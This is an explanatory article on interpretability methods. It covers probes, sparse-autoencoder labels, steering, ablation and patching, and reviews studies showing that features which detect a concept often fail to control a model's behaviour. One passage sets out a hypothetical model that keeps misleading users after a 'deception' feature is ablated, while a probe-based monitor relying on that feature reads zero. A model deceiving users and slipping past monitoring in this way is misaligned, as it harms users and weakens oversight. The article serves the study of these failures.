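# Interventionist standards for interpretability claims: when a feature that reads well fails to control behavior

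## What is a feature, and how do researchers read and change one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research in which people try to explain what a neural network does by examining and altering the numbers inside it. Much of the work consists of naming parts of the network, which are usually called "features". A researcher notices that a quantity inside the network is high whenever a text praises something, or whenever a photograph contains a dog, and names the quantity after that concept. In doing so, the researcher makes a claim about the network, and some of the evidence people offer for such claims supports only half of what is claimed.

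In a hypothetical example, a language model has a feature labeled "positive sentiment". Across thousands of hotel reviews, the feature is active on the cheerful ones and close to zero on the angry ones, so a person could sort the reviews almost without error using only its activity. A researcher then turns the feature up while the model writes a review, but the review is no more cheerful than before. Turning the feature up further makes the text repetitive but still not cheerful.

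The sentence "this feature represents positive sentiment" combines two claims. The claim about reading is that the feature's activity tracks the sentiment of the text, so measuring it tells us something about the text. The claim about control is that changing the activity changes what the model writes in the way the feature's name predicts. The first claim holds for the hotel feature, but the second does not. Theories of representation differ on whether a feature must meet both conditions to represent anything. People can easily assume the second claim once they have evidence for the first. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes an unstated assumption behind much of the field's ambition, that whatever detects a behavior inside a model also controls it or lies close to what does.

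### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights that determine this arithmetic. The weights then stay fixed, so only the lists change from one input to the next. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, usually written h. In Gemma 2-2B, the small Google model that Galeone and colleagues mostly work on, h has 2,304 entries.

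Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. What makes it convenient for researchers is that a layer does not overwrite it. The layer adds to it:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Applying the rule at every layer means that the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

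So if a researcher adds something to the stream at a middle layer, it stays in the sum that all later layers take as input. It may still not affect the text, because a later layer may add something that cancels it or the later arithmetic may be insensitive to it. The operations below also apply to image models, which have layers and activations too.

A list of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Moving along it raises some entries and lowers others in fixed proportions. Researchers now look mostly for directions that span multiple neurons, which are the single entries in the list, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Early studies of image classifiers had suggested that each neuron might stand for one concept, such as "red" or "vertical edge". The search for directions is based on the linear representation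 hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some people use it for a component inside the model and others for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Definitions of features as model components also differ. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as simply a subspace, meaning a direction or a small set of directions, and treat whether it means anything as a further empirical question.

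The choice of definition matters because the stricter one excludes the hotel feature as a sentiment feature for failing half the test, while the looser one still counts it as a feature but leaves its name in dispute. The looser definition seems preferable when the evidence is in question, because it leaves the answer to experiments. A feature in this sense is a candidate, usually a direction or one unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below).

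### Reading a feature

The simplest tool for reading is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects reviews, marks each as positive or negative, runs the model on them and stores the activations. The probe then computes a score:

s = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding the results. For example, if h = (3, 1), w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0, the score is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. The score measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. Training adjusts w and the constant b until high scores go with positive reviews, without changing the language model. To classify a whole text, one can average the scores of its tokens and compare the average with a threshold.

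An accurate probe shows that information can be recovered from a model, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* with the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize the point as "decodability is not causality" in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing model components.

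A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of mostly zero values:

z = f(Eh + c)

Here E is a matrix and c a constant vector, both learned, and f in the simplest design replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

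ĥ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ + d

Each v is one unit's direction, each z is that unit's activity on the current token, and d is another learned constant. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the total size of the z values. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, meaning that it describes each activation with only a few of its many units. Zhang and colleagues report that an SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many units as h has entries. Researchers read an SAE feature by looking up its z.

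This training does not name the features. Labels are added afterwards, usually by a language model that reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Some researchers also test the description. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a second call to a language model provides the description and ten texts, five of which activate the feature, and the model has to pick out those five. A good result shows that the description predicts when the feature is active. The test does not examine the output of the model being studied, so even a good result does not show that the feature affects that output.

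### Changing a feature

Steering is the most direct way to test control. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. The direction v can be a probe's w or an SAE unit's decoder direction. Researchers also often compute v by subtracting the average activation on gloomy texts from the average on cheerful ones. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model goes back to normal as soon as the researcher stops adding the vector.

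In the two-number example, steering with v = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 2 changes (3, 1) to (4.6, 2.2) and raises the probe's score from 3 to 5. Whenever v is the probe's own direction and has length one, steering raises the score at that layer by exactly α, in any network and whatever the direction stands for. A higher score after steering is therefore no evidence that the direction controls the model's behavior. That evidence has to come from the text the model goes on to write.

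Ablation takes something away. For an SAE unit, the researcher subtracts the unit's contribution:

h′ = h − zᵢvᵢ

To remove a direction v of length one, researchers compute h′ = h − (v · h)v, which in the example leaves (0.6, −0.8) and brings the score to zero. To remove a whole component, such as one attention head, they replace its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the model still writes cheerful reviews as readily as before, the removed part is apparently not necessary on those prompts. It may still have contributed before it was removed, because another part of the network may be able to do the same work.

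Activation patching uses two runs. Suppose text A begins "The hotel was lovely, and the staff were" and text B begins "The hotel was filthy, and the staff were". The researcher runs the model on A and stores the activation at a chosen layer and token. Then the model runs on B, and at the same place the researcher overwrites B's activation with A's:

h(B) ← h(A)

The measure of the effect is the difference that the swap makes to some number computed from the output:

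effect = m(B with the swap) − m(B without it)

Here m could be the model's score for "friendly" as the next word minus its score for "rude". A large positive effect means that the activation at that place carries information that raises the score for "friendly" relative to "rude". That information may not be sentiment, because patching a full activation copies everything that differs between the two runs at that place, including the identity of the word "lovely".

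Ablation and patching both set part of the network to a value it would not otherwise have had, let everything downstream recompute, and compare the results. They differ in the value used. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) stress that the choice between zero, an average and a value from another input strongly affects which components look important. Both methods involve changing the network and observing the effect, which probing and labeling do not. Zhang and colleagues accordingly rate the causal strength of ablation and patching as strong and that of probing as weak.

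### Monitors and controls

The distinction matters because people want features for two jobs, one of which is monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. Probes are cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double the bill.

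A monitor only needs to read a feature. When the score passes the threshold, something outside the model responds, so it does not matter whether the model itself uses the direction w. The hotel feature would make a good monitor of sentiment. Kramár and colleagues name inputs that differ from the training data, especially very long prompts, as a main problem for monitors. Such problems are failures of reading, and the right response to them is more or better reading evidence.

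Researchers also use features to control models, turning a feature up or down to make a model more truthful, for example, or less likely to flatter. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering as a way to adapt a model's behavior, and ties its success to finding places where a simple change yields "predictable behavioral effects". This is a demanding standard, and neither a label nor an accurate probe is enough to meet it.

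Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that intervening there changes refusal, the researcher has to intervene, and the claim then covers only the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn that people nonetheless use decodability to justify claims of control. Barez and colleagues note that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control. The criteria that philosophers of causation apply to such claims (invariance, specificity and proportionality) also require much more than one changed output.

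Mistaking a feature that tracks a behavior for one that controls it could do harm. A developer might find a feature labeled "deception", see that it is active whenever the model misleads a user, and ablate it. If the feature only tracked deception, the model would go on misleading users, and any monitor that relied on that feature would now read zero.

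## How much does a feature's label tell us?

People usually find a feature by its label. A developer who wants to ablate "deception" searches short descriptions of tens of thousands of SAE units and picks the one that matches. Language models write these descriptions, and the way they do so limits what a label can be evidence for.

### How models write and test labels

The usual procedure for SAEs dates from 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers ran a language model over a body of text, recorded one feature's activity on every token and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They took the 20 passages with the highest activity and gave five of them, numbers included, to GPT-4, which wrote a description. Then came the test. GPT-3.5 received the description and ten further passages, five with high activity and five random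 ones, and had to guess the feature's activity on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses g and the real activity a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]

Here ā and ḡ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later tests use yes-or-no predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives a judge model the feature's description and 14 passages in shuffled order. Two are the passages where the feature is most active, two come from a sample weighted towards high activity, and ten are random. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a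 judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 71%.

Different tests can also give the same label different scores. Detection checks whether the label can be used to tell if a passage contains anything that activates the feature, while fuzzing marks some tokens in the passage and checks whether they fit the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared these with simulation, an older method that uses the label to guess the feature's activity on every token. Detection and simulation scores had a correlation of only 0.44, and one feature's label scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

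Researchers have since made the tests harder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions and check each other's, and the test includes passages that activate the feature only weakly. Some of the passages that don't activate the feature do activate another one with a similar direction, which should expose labels that are too broad.

Even the harder tests provide evidence only about reading. If someone changed all the later layers so that they no longer used a feature, the feature could not affect the output, but its label and score would stay the same.

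### How good is the evidence about reading?

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The tests come from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and labels for open models. Its active examples are mostly 17-token windows centered on the feature's strongest activity, so the middle token is almost always among the marked ones. In the inactive examples it almost never is. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked and never looks at the label. Averaged over active and inactive examples, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, against 83.8% for the language models that did read the label. (Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.)

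The labels still help to predict activity. In the few test items where the rule and the right answer disagreed, the language models rarely followed the rule. Chen also cut new windows at random points, which removes the clue, and had a commercial decision model predict the activity of 49 features. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when the model was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. But a score such as 0.84 means little unless we know what a scorer could get without the label.

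A second problem is where the predictable activity comes from. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues scored its answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen active example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

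The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The scores then fell close to chance.

This is probably because a random network still processes the word "coffee" in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a unit that is active on that word, and a judge given the label "the word coffee" can predict the unit's activity very well. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activate each feature. In the random models it was often one or a few at every depth, whereas in the trained models features in later layers were active on more tokens. They conclude only that a high average label score is not enough to establish that SAEs find something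 in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

The label of a coffee feature can score well even in a transformer with random weights, which can't write about coffee and so has no such behavior for the feature to control.

### Coffee, coffins and soccer

To see how a particular label goes wrong, we have to look at individual cases rather than averages over many features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They wanted to repeat Anthropic's well-known demonstrations of feature steering on an open model and see how far the results generalize. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

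In Ronge and colleagues' first example, a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaves as its label predicts. It is active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers fed in sentences ranging from quantum physics to cappuccino, its activity rose as the sentences came closer to the topic. Steering the feature also changed what the model wrote about coffee. Given "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model continued with a margarita, and at a steering strength of 2 it continued with coffee. At −2, the model continued a sentence with an unnamed "100% natural" product where it had previously written about Arabica coffee. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels predict.

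A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", and therefore on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote "coffin", but when they turned the feature strongly down, it wrote about a "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, responds to "mor" and is also active on "morsel" and "morals".

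In the coffin case, the "coff" feature consistently tracks its input and controls behavior, and only its label is wrong. The hotel feature, by contrast, tracked sentiment without controlling it. The labeling model was probably given many passages with "coffee" and few with "coffin", and nothing in those passages showed whether the feature responded to the drink or to the string of letters.

Labels can also fail to tell features apart. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fit it especially well, such as "WiFi" for the café feature, and measured how active all five features were on each list. If the labels were accurate, each list should have activated the feature with that label most. This happened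 for only two of the five lists. On the words for coffee's cultural significance, the general coffee feature was almost four times as active as the feature with the matching label, after rescaling.

One of the five, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responds to what follows "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not to the word "coffee" alone. Across all layers, Ronge and colleagues counted more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three share the label "references to coffee" but differ in when they are active and in what they do under steering, so a person choosing by label can't tell which of them they are getting.

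Steering sometimes had unexpected effects even when a feature's label seemed plausible. The only tennis feature in layer 16 is labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms". Given "My favorite sport is", the unaltered model wrote about baseball. With the feature steered at a strength of 1, it wrote about soccer and then basketball, without mentioning tennis. At a strength of 2, it wrote about tennis. Steering a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths that Ronge and colleagues tried.

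The soccer result is weaker evidence than the coffin result. Ronge and colleagues show one continuation for each strength, generated with a fixed random seed. Baseball and soccer are both likely answers to the prompt, so any small disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. Adding a random direction of the same size would help show whether the change depended on the tennis feature.

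Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked their examples and lacked the resources to test features exhaustively or draw a representative sample. They present the cases as a warning against generalizing from Anthropic's successes. The cases show that these failures exist and are easy to find, but larger measurements are needed to determine how common they are.

### Detection and steering on the same concepts

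*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests the two claims side by side. It uses 500 SAE feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and treats each label as a concept. A language model wrote texts that express each concept. The benchmark also includes texts that don't express it, some of them made deliberately difficult by using a word from the same area in a different sense.

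For detection, each method had to tell the two kinds of text apart, and the score is again the AUROC. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept, at 14 different strengths. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

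steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Our hotel feature would score 0 at every strength, because the reviews never become more cheerful. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
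| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The figures are averages over the four layers. Prompting, which means telling the model in words to include the concept, steered the model best by a wide margin. SAE features did worse than taking the difference between two averages, one of the simplest methods.

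The two SAE rows matter most for the value of labels. A detection score of 0.695 means that many features were poor detectors of the very concept in their own label, once the test used newly written texts. Wu and colleagues then ignored the labels and searched for the SAE feature that best separated a set of training examples. Detection rose to 0.917, close to a probe, but steering did not improve at all. As they put it, "better classification does not directly lead to better steering". Much stronger evidence about reading had added nothing to control. (Probes have an even wider gap between the two scores.)

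Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor results to the labels, which they took from Neuronpedia. These labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. A steering score also depends on the label, because the judge looks for the concept in the label. If a feature labeled "references to coffee" actually promotes the letters "coff", the judge checks the text for coffee and may give it a 0. A low score can therefore mean that the feature has no effect, or that it has an effect that its label doesn't describe.

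### Do SAEs with better labels steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher label scores also have higher steering scores. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's label score with the SAEBench method, as the share of passages on which the judge correctly predicts a feature's activity. For the steering score, they used the AxBench method and averaged over 100 of the SAE's features.

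To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. Take any two of the 90 SAEs. The pair counts as agreement if the SAE with the better label score also has the better steering score, and as disagreement if it has the worse one. Leaving ties aside:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The 90 SAEs make 4,005 pairs, and τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The two scores put roughly 65% of the pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated scores. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

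So an SAE with better labels is somewhat more likely to be good for steering. But the analysis doesn't show whether features with better labels steer better within one SAE, because every number in it describes a whole SAE. Suppose SAE A has one feature with a label score of 0.9 and a steering score of 0.1, and another with 0.7 and 0.3. SAE B has one with 0.7 and 0.0, and another with 0.5 and 0.2. On average A beats B on both scores, so the pair counts as agreement, but inside each SAE the feature with the better label steers worse. The correlation of 0.298 is compatible with this pattern and with its opposite, so it can't help someone choose between two features of the same SAE.

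Wang and colleagues suspected that many features do not steer and were obscuring the results. They therefore selected features by how much turning one up changes the model's confidence about the next token. They measured confidence by the average of −log p over the most likely next tokens, and compared it with and without the change. This method requires an intervention but no label. Choosing the features with the largest change in either direction raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328.

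They then compared each SAE's label score with its percentage gain in steering score from this selection and found a correlation of −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their abstract says the relation between interpretability and utility vanishes for the best features, but the result supports only the narrower conclusion that good labels do not indicate how much an SAE has to gain from better selection. If selection doubled every SAE's steering score, the percentage gains would all be equal and label scores could not predict them, yet the SAEs with better labels might still have higher steering scores.

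### Choosing features by what they do

One possible defense of SAEs is that many of their features may control behavior, but people may have been selecting the wrong ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) note in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that earlier studies had already found that labels written from activations can fail a causal test, and that some researchers had proposed describing features by their effect on outputs.

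Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both start from the feature's decoder direction v. Multiplying v by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into next-token scores produces a list of the 20 tokens that the direction favors most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up strongly. They then looked at the highest-ranked token from the list and computed:

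P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without that change. It is close to 1 if the change makes a listed token almost certain to come next, and close to 0 if the listed tokens stay unlikely.

In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and late layers showed the reverse. A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school school school". A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering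 with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues then returned to the AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-9B and dropped all features with an output score below 0.1. The average steering score for SAEs was 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own rerun without the filter had already scored 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

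Arad and colleagues improved control by adding the output score, which comes from intervening on the model. Labeling leaves out this kind of evidence, so their result partly restores the case for steering with SAEs but not the case for trusting labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen obtained a more surprising result in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), because their method relies mostly on activations. They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model for descriptions. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which an SAE feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then matched features to tags by an F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few posts without it, and corrected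 the score for how rare each tag is. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts and features with a minimum output score. The 50 best matches from each forum went on to the steering test.

On the AxBench measure, features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but worse than prompting. Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with tags like "baseball" than with Neuronpedia's labels. But the judge's rating for the concept alone, which strongly favored prompting with Neuronpedia's labels, was nearly equal for prompting and feature steering with the tags.

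Jørgensen and Hansen then removed the output-score requirement, the only part of the method that involves an intervention, and performance dropped only modestly. So good enough evidence about what features detect can pick out ones that control behavior. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing features by detection did not help steering at all. This may be because Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every one of 500 given concepts, however poor the best candidate was. Jørgensen and Hansen started from SAEs with about 131,000 features and kept only the 50 best matches per forum, all of them for popular topics. Their result shows that some features both read well and control behavior, but it may not hold for a feature that somebody looks up because they need that particular concept.

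### Is the fault in the features or in their names?

Some failures clearly come from a wrong label. If the "references to coffee" feature were relabeled "the letters 'coff'", the label would correctly describe both what activates the feature and what changing it does. A labeling model could find this label from activations alone if it were given enough passages about coffins.

The "primary" feature is harder to classify. Its label accurately describes when it is active, but turning it up does not make the model write "primary". It does eventually make the model write "school", as one would expect if the word "primary" had just appeared in the text. The label could mean either that the feature is active because the word has just appeared or that the feature makes the word appear next. People who want to steer the model tend to assume the second meaning, but the labeling procedure only tests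 something like the first.

Better labels would solve only part of the problem, though. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the features their method selected with randomly chosen ones, this time giving both groups their original Neuronpedia labels. The selected features still steered better, with or without the output-score requirement. Since both groups' labels came from the same source, the difference suggests that some features themselves control the model's behavior better than others.

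Many features may give no control over the model's output, at least for the words they appear to stand for. In Arad and colleagues' sample, even a very low output score threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of features. Computing an output score takes a single run of the model on a three-word prompt, which is less work than writing the label took.

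## Why can a direction that detects a concept fail to change behavior?

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) describe a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that predict a behavior differ from those that steer it. They credit the term to Wattenberg and Viégas (2024). The probes in AxBench are an example, since they detected concepts well but steered badly.

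Bhalla and colleagues think a likely reason is that probes and steering vectors pick up spurious correlations. A sentiment probe might respond to exclamation marks, for instance. Better training texts would help, but even a probe trained on perfect data can be a poor steering direction.

### The best detector cancels noise

Suppose a researcher has activations from texts that express a concept and from texts that don't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups. The mean difference is:

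Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Activations also vary within each group, because texts differ in length, topic and much else. The within-class covariance Σ is a table of this variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of h, and the other cells hold how strongly two entries vary together. A probe w separates the groups well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the spread of scores inside a group:

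d′ = (w · Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw)

The direction with the largest d′ is the Fisher discriminant, which is the mean difference corrected by the covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that no other score separates the groups better if both are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

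Suppose h has only two entries. The concept raises h₁ by 1 on average and has no effect on h₂, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so when h₁ is high for some reason other than the concept, h₂ is usually high too.

This is like having one microphone next to a singer and another by the window. The microphone by the singer picks up singing and traffic, and the one by the window picks up only traffic. Someone who wants to know whether anybody is singing should subtract the window recording from the other one. The Fisher discriminant does the same:

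Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

Only the proportions of the weights matter, so the detector's score can be written as h₁ − 0.9h₂. The gap between the two groups is still 1, but the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Measured in standard deviations, the gap grows from 1 to 2.29, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 with the mean difference to 0.95 with the detector.

The effect of steering also depends on what the later layers compute. Suppose they compute h₁ + h₂, and the text gets more cheerful as this sum rises. A step of length one along the mean difference raises the sum by 1. The detector scaled to length one is (0.74, −0.67), so a step along it raises the sum by only 0.07, because the decrease in h₂ cancels almost all of the increase in h₁. The detector direction is therefore far worse for steering than the mean difference, even though it detects the concept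 better.

That result depends on the readout we stipulated. The table shows how far a step of length one moves three different readouts:

| Direction | AUROC | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| In between (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second entry only (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

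If the later layers compute h₁ − h₂, the detector steers better than the mean difference. This is plausible, since a network that uses the concept would benefit from canceling the noise. The activations determine which direction detects best, but which direction steers also depends on the readout, which can't be worked out from activations alone.

### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2014) addresses the same issue in brain imaging by distinguishing a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the measurements, and a pattern is the way the measurements change when the signal changes. A measurement can have a large weight in the filter without being related to the signal, so reading a filter as a pattern can be misleading. In our example, the filter has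 a weight of −0.9 on h₂, which the concept does not affect.

To get from a filter to its pattern, one multiplies it by the overall covariance of the activations, Σₕ. This covariance includes the difference between the groups as well as the variation inside them. With equally large groups, the variance of h₁ is then 1.25 instead of 1, and:

Σₕw = (1.25 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 × 1 − 1 × 0.9) = (0.44, 0)

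Up to its length, this is the mean difference again. Sadeghi and Becker show that the same holds for the Fisher discriminant in general.

A probe is a filter that reads a concept from the activation. Steering adds something to the activation, so the pattern seems more natural to add than the filter. The pattern describes how activations differ between two groups of texts, and it may still be useless for steering if the later layers don't use that difference.

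### What happens between the probe and the mean difference?

Earlier comparisons mostly put one trained probe against one mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps the correction for noise, and a very large λ removes it, which leaves the mean difference. In our example, λ = 1 gives the direction in between. With real models, λ is also needed because Σ has no inverse on its own. Σ has thousands of rows, and the researchers had fewer examples than that.

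The experiments covered two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people and models into common mistakes. The steering effect was the change in how much more likely the true answer was than the best false one, according to the model. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

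A direction could score higher in such a comparison simply by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjusted each direction's steering strength so that all directions had the same small side effect. They measured this side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, as the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering.

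In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ close to τ, the average within-group variance per entry of h. These probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions had a λ between 10 and 316 times τ and were much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

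They then repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they compared the directions within one standard error of the best probe with those within one standard error of the best steering direction. The steering set was shifted towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 cases, though the two sets overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered the model.

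Sadeghi and Becker also checked the geometric explanation. They assumed that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behavior. They then predicted each direction's steering effect from its angle to the mean difference and the strength that the side-effect limit allowed. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. But for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the directions in between steered better than predicted, so something besides the mean difference mattered there.

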